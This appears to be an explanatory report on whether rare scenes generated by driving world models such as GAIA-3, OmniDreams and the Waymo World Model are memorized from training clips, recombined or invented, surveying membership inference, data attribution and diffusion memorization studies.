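# Telling memorized rare cases from invented ones in generative simulators used for safety testing

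## What are generative simulators, and why does it matter where their rare cases come from?

A generative simulator, or world model, is a learned model that generates what a vehicle's or robot's sensors would record next, given the machine's actions and a description or starting scene. Developers of self-driving cars use these models to test driving software in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. Because the models learn from recordings, an unusual scene they generate could be memorized from a recording or invented.

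Suppose an engineer asks a generative simulator for a residential street under standing water and tests the company's driving software on it. The software slows down but keeps going, into water deep enough to stall the car. The simulator may have more or less replayed a clip of a real flood, combined the water from one recording with the street from another, or produced water that rises and moves in a way no recording supports. These possibilities can look the same on the screen, but in the last case the fault may lie with the simulator rather than the driving software.

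Flooded roads are still a problem for robotaxis. In April 2026, an unoccupied car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, detected flood water and slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

Waiting for such events to happen on the road is slow. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, there is about one crash per 535,000 miles in the United States, and 0.064% of crashes involve a tree. That works out to one tree collision in about 836 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. At the national rate, there would probably be no tree collisions in that distance.

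An older kind of simulator reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions and lets the car drive through it again. This works near the recorded route, but the picture breaks down further away because the cameras never captured what was there. A generative simulator fills the gap with plausible content, which must come from its training data, the engineer's instructions or the model's own extrapolation.

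### How a video world model works

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these models, from Wayve, a London company that develops driving software. The model combines a video compressor with a much larger network of 8.4 billion parameters that predicts how the compressed video continues.

A compressor first shrinks the raw video, which is too large to work with easily. Twenty-four frames of 448 by 960 pixels, with three color values per pixel, contain about 31 million numbers. The compressor turns them into three grids of 14 by 30 cells with 64 numbers per cell, or 80,640 numbers in all, 384 times fewer. This compact version is called the latent code. A decoder turns latent codes back into video at the end.

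The large network works only on latent codes, and it learns by removing noise. That makes GAIA-2 a diffusion model: a generator trained to remove noise from data, which produces new samples by starting from noise and removing it step by step. During training Wayve takes the latent code of a real clip, leaves the first part untouched as context, and mixes the rest with random noise. If x is the real code, ε the noise and τ a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is

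τx + (1 − τ)ε

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the clean clip at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture and predicts x − ε, the direction from the noise to the real data. The training loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true direction.

For an example with single numbers instead of whole codes, let x be 2, ε be −1 and τ be 0.25. The mixture is then −0.25 and the correct direction is 3. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way in that direction gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, the original value. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise, with no original to recover. It predicts a direction, takes a small step along it, and repeats until the noise is gone. Researchers call this variant of diffusion "flow matching".

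The loss measures only how well the network recovers training clips from noise. The network could lower the loss by learning how water generally behaves or by storing one particular clip of a flood, and the loss alone does not show which has happened.

Engineers steer the result through conditioning, which is extra information that the network receives along with the noise. In training, each clip comes with the car's speed and the curvature of its path, three-dimensional boxes around other road users, and labels for details such as country, weather, time of day, lanes and traffic lights. The network learns to connect these inputs with what the cameras show, so an engineer can later set them by hand to produce rain, a left turn or a truck at a chosen spot. The engineer can also use text, through CLIP, a separate model that represents pictures and captions in a common form. Generation can start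 with or without real frames, because Wayve varies how many the network receives in training and sometimes provides none.

Engineers don't have to specify everything. Wayve randomly hides parts of the box information during training so that the model learns to fill in missing details, such as which way a truck faces. A truck facing the wrong way may therefore be the engineer's choice. If the model supplied the direction instead, the training data is the natural place to look for its origin.

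A test adds a loop around all this. NVIDIA, the chip company, lays out the steps for its simulator OmniDreams:

1. The driving software receives camera frames and issues an action, such as braking.
2. A separate program works out where the car now is and updates the state of the scene.
3. OmniDreams takes the new state, a text prompt and its memory of recent frames, and generates the next few frames.
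4. Those frames go back to the driving software, and the cycle starts again.

The model generates the flood in the engineer's test as the test runs, so if the software had braked earlier, the model would have generated different water. After the first moments, the model builds mostly on frames it generated itself, so a scene that starts close to a real recording can end up very different from it.

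### The Waymo World Model and its two layers of data

In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the camera images and lidar data that its cars would record. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in space. Engineers control the simulator through the car's driving actions, the layout of the road and its traffic, and text.

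Waymo's published demonstrations include scenes of a tornado, an elephant on the road, a malfunctioning truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The company says the model lets it explore "situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

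An event that Waymo's fleet has never observed is not necessarily new to the model, because the model has learned from two sets of data. The first is the general video on which Google DeepMind trained Genie 3, which Waymo describes as "an extremely large and diverse set of videos". The second is the data Waymo used to adapt the model to driving. Waymo has not said what that data was, but it almost certainly includes recordings from its own cars, since the lidar output has to match Waymo's sensors.

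The fleet's history is relevant only to the second layer. Waymo says the model can generate floods, tornadoes and elephants because Genie 3 learned about the world from a large and varied collection of video. People film these things all the time, so the collection very likely includes some of them. The flooded cul-de-sac could therefore closely resemble a single news clip, or be a mixture of a hundred clips, even if no Waymo car has ever been near a flood. The phrase about the fleet is compatible with either.

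The camera image and lidar data in a single scene can also have different origins. Ordinary video contains no lidar. If no Waymo car has ever driven up to an elephant, the training data very likely has no record of laser pulses reflecting off one, and the model must generate the point cloud from what it has learned about other objects. The elephant's image might then have a close source in the training data while its lidar data has none. This is an inference from Waymo's description of the training, and nobody has measured it, but testers may need to trace the source of each sensor's data separately.

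A real event can also enter a scene through the simulator's input instead of its training data. Waymo can convert an ordinary dashcam or phone video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and one of its demonstrations follows a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle before switching to generated images. In such cases, checking the input takes far less work than searching the training data.

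Training driving simulators in two layers, first on general visual data and then on driving footage, is becoming common. NVIDIA gives more detail than Waymo about its layers. It started from its general video model, Cosmos, and then trained on 21,000 hours of driving. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) places Cosmos among general-purpose models that learn from internet-scale visual data. *HelloWorld* (2026), another driving simulator, also starts from a general video model. Watching NVIDIA's driving footage alone would take one person about seven years at eight hours a day, and the general data may not be available to the tester at all if another company collected it.

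The base models change quickly. Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, in late October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the model's limits: visual details and objects can drift as a simulation runs, the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and continuous interaction lasts about a minute. It does not mention Waymo, which as of early December 2026 had not announced a version of its simulator built on Genie 4. Changing the base model would replace the first layer of data, so a finding about where a scene came from in one version of a simulator would not carry over to the next.

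### GAIA-3, a simulator for evaluation

Wayve launched GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, in December 2025, and no newer version had appeared a year later. It has 15 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GAIA-2, and Wayve trained it on ten times as much data, from several continents and types of vehicle (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*).

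Wayve also changed the model's purpose, building GAIA-3 to evaluate driving software in three ways. The first generates safety-critical versions of a situation, to see what the software would have done if things had gone worse. The second shows the same situation as a different vehicle's cameras would see it. The third changes how a scene looks but not what happens in it, to test whether the software depends on conditions such as good light. Wayve says that early results in GAIA-3 closely match those on real roads, and it is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate simulators of this kind for safety evaluation.

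A simulator that isn't built on a general video model can still draw on outside data. GAIA-2's compressor learned partly by imitating DINO, an image model that others had already trained, and its text control relies on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. Neither model gives the simulator outside clips to replay, but both shape what it produces when someone asks for something rare in the driving data.

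When a simulator helps decide whether a car is safe, the origin of its scenes matters because the car and the simulator may have learned from the same recordings. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo says that a single foundation model powers its driving software, its simulator and the system that grades the driving. NVIDIA has turned the simulator OmniDreams into driving software with some further training. If a test scene copies a clip that the driving software also trained on, passing is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Testers also cannot rely on a general certificate of quality for the simulator, because no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use, according to Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*.

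### Two methods and how to read their scores

The obvious way to find a scene's source is to search the training data for scenes that look similar. Two other methods use the model itself.

Membership inference estimates from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training set. A tester who suspects that a flood clip was memorized might add noise to it and check whether the simulator removes the noise unusually well.

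Training data attribution scores training records by how much they contributed to a given output. For the generated flood, it would ideally rank the training clips from most to least influential.

Researchers usually report the accuracy of membership inference as two numbers, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a test scores eight clips, and a higher score means a clip is more likely to be a member. Four members score 9, 6, 5 and 2. Four non-members score 7, 4, 3 and 1. The tester picks a threshold, say 4.5, and flags every clip that scores above it. This flags three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 8 removes the false positive, but the test then flags only one of the four members.

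AUC summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The eight clips form 16 member/non-member pairs, and the member scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69.

An average over all pairs can hide whether a test identifies any members reliably, which is what a tester most needs to know. Researchers measure this with the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members a test catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1 in 100 non-members. Suppose two tests both have an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. One identifies a tenth of the members with certainty and scores everything else at random. At 1% false positives, it catches about 11% of members. The other gives members very slightly higher scores on average,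 with scores in both groups following bell curves of the same shape, and it catches about 1.6%. The first test would sometimes settle the engineer's question about a flood clip, but the second almost never would.

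## What would make a generated case memorized, recombined or invented?

Researchers define memorization in several ways, and a scene can count as memorized under one definition but not another.

One of Waymo's demonstrations shows its car driving behind a vehicle with furniture piled precariously on top. Suppose an engineer asks a generative simulator for a truck that sheds its load on a motorway. In the generated scene, a brown sofa slides off the back, lands on one corner, rolls twice and stops across the middle lane. The driving software brakes too late, and the engineer wants to know whether the simulator memorized this event from its training data, recombined it from several examples or invented it.

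### Resemblance to a training record

Under the most common definition, a generated scene is memorized if it closely matches a training record. The engineer's scene would count as memorized if the training data contained a dashcam clip of a brown sofa falling off a similar truck and rolling the same way.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for memorization in small image generators by dividing the distance from a generated image to its nearest training image by the distance to the second nearest. The image counts as memorized if this ratio is below a chosen threshold. If the sofa scene is at distance 2 from one training clip and at least 10 from every other, its ratio is at most 0.2. An ordinary empty motorway might be at distance 2 from one clip and 2.1 from the next, which gives a ratio of about 0.95, because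 many clips look like it.

The ratio fails if the training data contains the same clip twice, because the two smallest distances are then almost equal and a close copy goes unflagged. This is a problem for rare events, because people repost good videos of them, such as a flying sofa, many times.

A generated video can copy content, motion or both from the training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the two kinds of memorization separately. A video contains memorized content if even one frame replicates a training frame or a training photo. It contains memorized motion if its pixels move from frame to frame in nearly the same way as in a training video, whatever the objects look like. Rahman and colleagues had earlier required every frame to match in both content and motion, which excludes videos that copy only one of the two.

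The scene of a sofa falling from a truck could copy its appearance or its motion from the training data. The truck and its load might match a photo in which nothing falls, in which case the fall must have come from somewhere else. Or the fall might match a clip of a wooden crate that lands on one corner and rolls twice, while the sofa itself looks like one in a furniture advertisement. Motion usually matters more in a braking test, because it determines when the sofa blocks the lane and how much of the lane it blocks. An engineer who finds a matching photo can tell that such a load exists, but not how it would land.

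Chen and colleagues wrote their definition with privacy in mind, and it would need changes for driving. Their filter ignores motion in which all the pixels move in the same direction, because any panning camera produces it. A camera on a moving car instead makes the picture spread outward from a point near the horizon. The filter would probably not remove this motion, so two unrelated drives down a straight motorway could count as copies of each other's motion. A tester would have to subtract the car's own movement and compare only the sofa's movement.

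The motion may also come from a training clip that nobody would think to check. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video models on simple simulated objects and found that in new situations the models imitated the closest training example. Color mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. If a driving simulator worked the same way, a brown sofa might fall like a brown cardboard box rather than a gray sofa.

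### More overlap than chance would give

A scene can also be recombined, meaning that its parts are copied from training data but no training record shows them together. The truck might come from one clip, the sofa from another and the motorway from a third. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of collage as one form of partial memorization.

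Overlap with the training data doesn't prove copying, though. A model that had learned perfectly what trucks look like would still generate some trucks that match those in its training data. Partial memorization therefore means producing more matches than fair sampling would. In fair sampling, the model picks every valid part with equal probability, whether or not the part appears in the training data. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues estimate the excess as

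λ = (Nc − Ng × f) / (Ng × (1 − f))

Ng is the number of valid parts the model generated, and Nc is how many of them appear in the training data. The fraction f is the share of all valid parts that the training data contains, which is also the share of matches expected from fair sampling. The result, λ, is the estimated share of parts that the model copied.

Suppose a model generates 1,000 parts and the training data contains 20% of all valid ones. Fair sampling would give about 200 matches, but the tester finds 360. Then λ = (360 − 200) / (1,000 × 0.8) = 160/800 = 0.2. The model behaves as if it copied 200 parts and sampled the other 800 fairly, with 160 of those 800 matching by chance.

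This rate describes many parts together and doesn't establish where any one of them came from. In the example, 160 of the 360 matches are coincidences, so if the sofa is among the matches, the chance that the model copied it is 200 in 360, or about 56%.

The estimate also depends heavily on f. If the training data contained 30% of the valid parts instead of 20%, the same 360 matches would give a λ of about 0.09, and at 36% λ would be zero. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could calculate f exactly because they used artificial strings built from known rules. Nobody can list every valid way for a sofa to fall off a truck, so for real footage f would be a guess.

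Even with the right f, λ counts every excess match as copying. A simulator that generates too many white vans would get a higher λ even if it never copied a particular van, because white vans are common in the training data.

Whether a case counts as recombined also depends on how big a part is. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Kamb and Ganguli predicted the output of several image generators with an average accuracy of 90%, using equations that assume only that the generator works on small patches of the image and that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This suggests that such generators build images largely from local pieces. If parts can be that small, nearly every generated image is recombined, but if a part is a whole street, almost nothing will match the training data. For the sofa, the most useful parts are probably the object and its path, because the driving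 software has to react to those.

### Dependence on a record

The counterfactual definition depends on whether the model would have produced the scene without a certain record in its training data, not on how closely the scene resembles that record. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) call an image attributable to a unit of training data if leaving that unit out, all else equal, would change the image. A unit can be a single picture or everything by one artist. The prompt and the random starting noise have to stay the same, because different noise would change the image anyway.

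To apply this to the sofa, the engineer would train a second simulator without the dashcam clip, start it from the same noise and see whether the sofa still falls the same way. The car's actions would also have to stay the same, since the simulator responds to them.

An older counterfactual definition applies to the training record, not the output. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares how well models perform on a document with and without it in their training data. Sule and colleagues adapt this to diffusion models by taking the average difference in the log-probability of generating the record. If training on the dashcam clip makes the model 1,000 times as likely to generate that clip, the score is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A high score means the model has memorized the clip, but the engineer's scene may still have come from elsewhere.

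A generated case can closely resemble a training example it doesn't depend on, and the reverse can also happen. Dai and Gifford generated an image with a model trained on 50,000 artworks and found that the closest training image was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by Thomas Jones. Leaving out all of Jones's work hardly changed the result. With a model trained on only 1,336 artworks, leaving out the painter of the closest match produced a significantly different image. Dai and Gifford suspect that large training sets contain the same features many times over, so leaving out any one source makes little difference. Similarly, the dashcam clip could be the closest match to the sofa scene even if leaving it out would hardly change the scene.

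Duplicates make the disagreement greater. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, built image generators with a separate component for each source of data, so that they could remove a source exactly without retraining. They then added near-duplicates of the sources for two invented characters. Each character stayed in the image when they removed one of its two sources, and disappeared only when they removed both. Similarly, if two drivers filmed the same falling sofa, leaving out one clip might change very little, so neither clip would count as the cause on its own, even if the generated scene obviously copied the event. Leave-K-out tests, which remove several records at once, are meant to catch such cases.

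A training record can also influence an output that it doesn't resemble. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) trained image generators on 384 small pictures, then retrained them with each picture left out in turn. For every generated image, they listed the eight training pictures that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 of 1,024 generated images, compared with about 159 expected by chance, and had none in common for the other 741. Noise from retraining may explain some of the mismatch. Still, a simulator might learn how heavy objects skid from a clip of a wardrobe at night, then generate a skid in a scene that looks very different.

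The right definition depends on the engineer's purpose. If the engineer is worried that the driving software trained on the same event, a close resemblance to a training clip is enough, whether or not the simulator needed that clip to generate the case. If the engineer wants to fix the simulator by changing its training data, it matters more whether the simulator needed the clip.

### Looking up, inferring membership and attributing

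Membership inference starts from a real record, but the engineer has only a generated scene, so someone must first find a real clip that the scene may be a copy of.

A company that has the training set can look up the clip, and if it found the clip by searching that set, it already knows the clip is there. Lookup can be harder when the set contains a cropped or recompressed copy that doesn't match the file exactly, but the company still has little reason to infer membership from the model's behavior when it can check its records.

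Membership inference is useful when the training data is closed, as it often is with a pretrained model from another company. Chen and colleagues studied LaVie, a video generator trained partly on Vimeo25M, a closed collection of 25 million clips. They could compare LaVie's output with its public training data but not with Vimeo25M. An engineer with a similar base model might find a viral video of a falling sofa on the web and use membership inference to estimate whether the model was trained on it.

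Even if a membership test correctly identifies a sofa clip as training data, that clip may have played no part in the engineer's scene. Every training clip is a member, and almost none of them has anything to do with the sofa. A model can also treat members differently without copying them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that image generators reconstruct noisy training images more accurately than noisy unseen images, and that this gap grows with longer training. They call this structural memorization, and it exists whether or not any particular output is a copy.

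Training data attribution starts from the generated scene, as the engineer needs. But it can only score records that the tester has, so it can't rank clips in a closed collection.

A search that finds no match for a generated scene may have missed the source. Even if the viral sofa video was not in the training data, another driver's video of the same event might have been. One matching record can be enough to call a scene memorized, but to call it invented, the engineer has to rule out every record, including those used to train the base model.

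### Origin and realism

A scene can be realistic or unrealistic whether it was memorized, recombined or invented. Realistic here means that objects move as they would on a real road.

| | Realistic motion | Unrealistic motion |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorized** | The sofa falls as it did in the dashcam clip, from a truck going at the same speed. | The sofa falls exactly as in the clip, but the truck is now going half as fast. |
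| **Invented** | No training record shows a sofa falling this way, but it slides and stops as a real one would. | The sofa disappears when it touches the road. |

Rahman and colleagues' experiments, as Chen and colleagues describe them, suggest how a memorized scene can go wrong. When video generators received the first frame of a training video, they continued it convincingly. When the researchers flipped or cropped that frame, they found visual errors in the continuation and attributed them to memorized motion. Chen and colleagues object that picture quality is an unreliable sign of memorization, since other things affect it. But a driving simulator faces a similar problem whenever the car does something that the driver in the original clip did not, because the rest of the scene has to respond to the new situation and a replay won't.

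A world model that predicts video from actions provides some evidence that simulators can generate realistic scenes with no counterpart in their training data. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) reports that the model generally predicted how cubes move when pushed, even in scenes with four or more cubes, which it had never seen in training, though cubes occasionally vanished. It is debatable whether these scenes are invented or recombined, because the model had seen smaller numbers of cubes being pushed. The model did worse on cloth and on materials made of many particles, so a falling mattress or a loose tarpaulin may be harder to simulate accurately than a rigid object such as a wardrobe.

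A tester also cannot judge realism by eye. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, asked three open video generators for simple scenes with specified physics, such as a ball falling under a given strength of gravity, and measured the results. In two of the three, the motion that could be tracked was smooth but had the wrong physical values. The random seed, which sets the starting noise, determined these values, and the request had no measurable effect.

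An error like that could change the result of the sofa test. A sofa takes about 0.78 seconds to fall three meters under normal gravity of 9.8 meters per second squared, and about 1.10 seconds at 5 meters per second squared. A car following at 30 meters per second, a normal motorway speed, travels more than nine meters in the extra time.

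## Do generative models store rare cases, and do they reproduce them?

Generative models can store a rare training record yet almost never reproduce it when researchers sample from them at random. The evidence comes from small image generators, but it matters for driving simulators because testers request specific rare events, such as a flood, instead of sampling at random.

The older expectation was that models mostly memorize rare examples. It came from classifiers, which assign labels such as "fire engine" to images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a classifier's answer on a training image depends on having trained on that image:

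memorization = P(correct label, trained with the image) − P(correct label, trained without it)

If a classifier labels a picture of an odd-looking fire engine correctly 90% of the time when the picture is in its training data and 20% of the time when it isn't, the score is the difference, 0.7. A picture of an ordinary fire engine might score 0.01, because the classifier can learn its label from other pictures.

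Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For each image, they compared the classifiers trained on it with those trained without it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. These were a mix of unusual examples, outliers and mislabeled pictures. Memorizing them was useful because the classifier often needed one unusual training image to recognize a similar test image.

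But a classifier only has to store a label for the unusual fire engine, while a generator learns to produce the picture itself. The classifier results don't show how often a generator would produce unusual pictures.

### Generators copy common-looking records first

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether diffusion models also memorize rare examples first. One reason to expect this is that outliers account for most of a model's remaining error once it has learned the general pattern, so further training should concentrate on them. But training reinforces common features more often, which could make records full of them easier to memorize.

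The rarity of a photo is hard to measure, so the researchers used artificial strings from a grammar. Every symbol in the grammar has four possible rules, each of which replaces it with two symbols. A string starts as a single symbol and has 16 after four rounds of replacement. The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings. The training set contained 20,000 of them, all different, so duplicates could not explain why a model memorized one string before another.

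The four rules had unequal probabilities in one of the rounds, which made some strings rare. The rule ranked k had a probability proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 1, the four rules have probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. In the second round, which replaces two symbols, a string that uses the most common rule twice is therefore 16 times as likely as one that uses the rarest rule twice.

At each checkpoint during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and noted which training strings had appeared for the first time. On average, more likely strings appeared earlier. This held for models with 25 million and 409 million parameters.

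The first round was an exception: when the researchers made its rules unequal, more likely strings no longer appeared earlier. They suggest that diffusion models learn each level of the grammar from how its symbols relate to their surroundings, and the starting symbol has none. Their checkpoints may also have been too far apart to show a small effect. The first round roughly corresponds to the kind of driving scene, such as a tornado, and later rounds to the scene's ingredients, such as an elephant on an ordinary street. The finding that models copy rare records later therefore applies better to rare ingredients than to rare kinds of scene.

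The models also went through a phase in which they copied almost no whole strings but produced the most common pieces too often and the rare ones too seldom. A simulator in this phase would generate too few unusual events, and a search for copied scenes might not reveal the problem.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 small photos of celebrities. They estimated how common each face was from 40 labels, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick", and again found that the model reproduced common-looking faces earlier. The same happened with only 1,000 photos, where copies eventually made up 98% of the output. The model still copied most of the rare faces, but later.

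A few records can account for a large share of the copies. In *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted how often a model that generates table rows copied each training row. In one dataset, 31.3% of the generated rows were copies. Retraining without a random tenth of the training rows reduced this to 26.4%, but retraining without the most-copied tenth reduced it to 19.4%.

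All these experiments count a record as memorized only when the model outputs a copy of it. If the model has stored a record but is very unlikely to generate it, the record will seem to have been memorized late or not at all.

### Measuring storage without sampling

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, found a way to check whether a diffusion model has stored an image without waiting for the model to generate it. They use the denoiser, the part of the model that receives a noisy image and a noise level, σ, and returns its best guess of the clean image. The test goes as follows:

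1. Take a clean image and choose a noise level σ.
2. Give the image to the denoiser as if it contained that much noise.
3. Feed the result back into the denoiser at the same σ, and repeat a set number of times.
4. Count the image as retained if no result differs from the original by more than a set fraction of the original's size.
5. Repeat with other noise levels to find the largest σ at which the model retains the image. This is the image's critical scale.

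At a high noise level, the input could plausibly have come from many training images, so the denoiser outputs a blend of them. Ordinary images quickly become unrecognizable in this blend, while the denoiser still returns a strongly memorized image almost unchanged.

An example with numbers in place of images shows the mechanism. Suppose the training data contains 99 copies of an ordinary record at 0 and one rare record at 10. A perfect denoiser returns a weighted average of 0 and 10. Each record's weight is its number of copies times e^(−distance²/2σ²), where distance is measured from the current input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

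If denoising starts at the rare record, the result depends on the noise level σ. When σ is 2, the rare record has about 2,700 times the weight of all the ordinary copies combined, so the denoiser returns 9.996 and stays there. When σ is 3, the rare record has only 2.6 times their weight. Repeated denoising then gives 7.23, 1.08 and almost exactly 0, so the rare record is lost. The critical scale lies between these noise levels, at about 2.4.

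López Amado and colleagues proved how the critical scale of a perfect denoiser depends on a record's distance d from its only neighbor and its share θ of the training data. For small θ, it is approximately

σ_c ≈ d / √(2 log(1/θ))

where log is the natural logarithm. For a training set of 10,000 records, the formula gives these values:

| Distance to neighbor | Copies of the record | Critical scale |
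|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.66 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 32 | 2.95 |

Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only 4%, and 32 copies raise it by 27%. The formula predicts how the scale changes better than it predicts the exact value. In the example with the ordinary and rare records, it gives 3.3, but the exact value is 2.4.

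Real training sets have many neighbors at different distances, but the pattern is similar. With a perfect denoiser for a real set of images, doubling the distance multiplied the critical scale by 1.95, and doubling the number of copies multiplied it by 1.06. In trained networks, the factors were 4.25 and 1.49. The distances in the trained-network experiment covered less than one doubling, so the 4.25 is partly an extrapolation.

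To check that the critical scale responds to memorization, López Amado and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training photos, and repeated some of the photos up to 800 times. About a third of the model's outputs were copies of the repeated photos. The median critical scale was between 1.04 and 1.43 for photos that appeared at least eight times in the training data, compared with 0.142 for photos that appeared once and 0.137 for photos that were not in it.

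The last two figures are almost the same, and the AUC for telling photos seen once from unseen ones was only 0.528. A low critical scale therefore doesn't show that a record was absent from the training data. The model may have learned from an ordinary photo without storing it in a form the test can detect.

### Outliers that a model stores but doesn't generate

To study rare records, López Amado and colleagues trained a pair of models, A and B, on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos and planted extra images in each. The extra images came from four sources:

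- other CIFAR-10 photos, which resemble the rest of the training data
- photos from CIFAR-100 that show kinds of objects missing from CIFAR-10
- photos of house numbers, from a dataset called SVHN
- colored handwritten digits, based on the MNIST dataset, which were the most unusual

From each source, 36 images went into A, 36 different ones into B and 100 into neither. The planted images appeared 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times, with six images at each number of copies. Because the models shared their other training data, the researchers could compare a model that had trained on a given image with one that hadn't.

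They then generated 100,000 images from each model and looked for copies of the planted images. Images planted four times or fewer almost never appeared in the output, regardless of source. Copies started to appear for images planted about eight times, and every image planted 16 or more times appeared at least once.

The critical scale gave a different result. The researchers flagged a planted image if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of the unplanted images from the same source, which set the false positive rate at 5%.

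| Source of planted images | Copies needed for reliable detection by critical scale | Never-sampled images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 88.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4 | 48.6% |
| Similar photos (CIFAR-10) | 8 | 25.6% |
| Photos of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 8 | 22.0% |

The models had stored most of the handwritten digits that they never generated. The critical scale for a digit planted only once was typically three times as large in the model trained on it as in the other model. For a CIFAR-10 photo planted once, the ratio was 1.02, which is practically no difference.

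The planted images also made up a far smaller share of the models' output than of the training data. Each training set had 11,512 records, counting duplicates. A model that returned its training records at random would have produced an image planted four times about 35 times in 100,000 samples, and one planted eight times about 69 times. The actual averages were at most 0.25 for images with up to four copies and between 1.3 and 13.6 for those with eight.

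These results are stronger for the handwritten digits than for the photos. The test flagged only 22% of the hidden CIFAR-100 photos, while falsely flagging 5% of unplanted ones. The samples were also small, with only 36 images per source planted four times or fewer across both models. The drift limit the researchers had chosen in advance, 2% of the image's size, worked only for the handwritten digits, so they tried others and settled on a limit of 20% after a single pass through the denoiser. Limits between 10% and 50% gave similar results, so the findings are less likely to depend on a lucky choice.

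The two 2026 studies measure different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about rare records. López Amado and colleagues tested whether a model returns a record when it starts from that record, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether it reaches the record from random noise. An isolated record has no close neighbors to blend with, so a model can store it after seeing it once. But very few random starting points lead to it, because it makes up such a small part of the data.

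A model can also store ordinary records without reproducing them. López Amado and colleagues trained another model on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photos, each included once. Only 4 of its 50,000 generated images were copies, yet the critical scale separated training photos from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.897. A company that finds almost no copies among 50,000 scenes generated by its simulator has therefore learned little about what the simulator has stored.

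### What a prompt changes

Asking a simulator for a flooded cul-de-sac makes it much more likely to draw on training records of flooded cul-de-sacs. In López Amado and colleagues' theory, a caption affects a perfect denoiser only by changing the weight of each training record, just as duplicating records would.

Suppose one training clip in a million shows a flooded cul-de-sac. A model that returned its training clips at random would produce that clip about once in a million samples. If a prompt with the clip's caption raised its share to one in a hundred, the model would produce it 10,000 times as often, but the clip's critical scale would grow by only about half, assuming a single neighbor at the same distance as before. A prompt can therefore make the model much more likely to copy a stored clip without the model having stored it much more firmly.

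Many generators also use guidance, a setting that strengthens the caption's effect on the output. If a caption makes one clip ten times as likely and another twice as likely, doubling the strength of the guidance raises these factors to roughly 100 and 4. This could push the model further toward the few clips that fit the caption best.

López Amado and colleagues measure the effect of a caption with the caption gap:

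caption gap = log(critical scale with the caption) − log(critical scale without a caption)

If an image's critical scale is 1.2 with its caption and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive gap means the model retains the image more strongly when given the caption.

The test used Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older text-to-image model. It compared 94 ordinary training images with 70 that the model was known to copy whole and 24 that it copied in part. The absolute size of the caption gap, measured separately for each part of the image, identified the wholly copied images with an AUC of 0.997 and the partly copied ones with an AUC of 0.993. An existing method, which compares the model's noise predictions with and without the caption, scored 0.999 on both, so the caption gap isn't needed just to find prompts that trigger copying.

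The gap is more useful for checking whether a particular image and caption belong together. For the partly copied images, it separated correct captions from swapped ones with an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.696 for the better of two versions of the existing method. The gap can also show which part of an image the model memorized. In one case, it was large across a room that looked the same in every generated image and near zero on the curtains, whose pattern varied. A similar map of a driving scene might show that the street was copied but the flood water was not, although nobody has tried this on a simulator.

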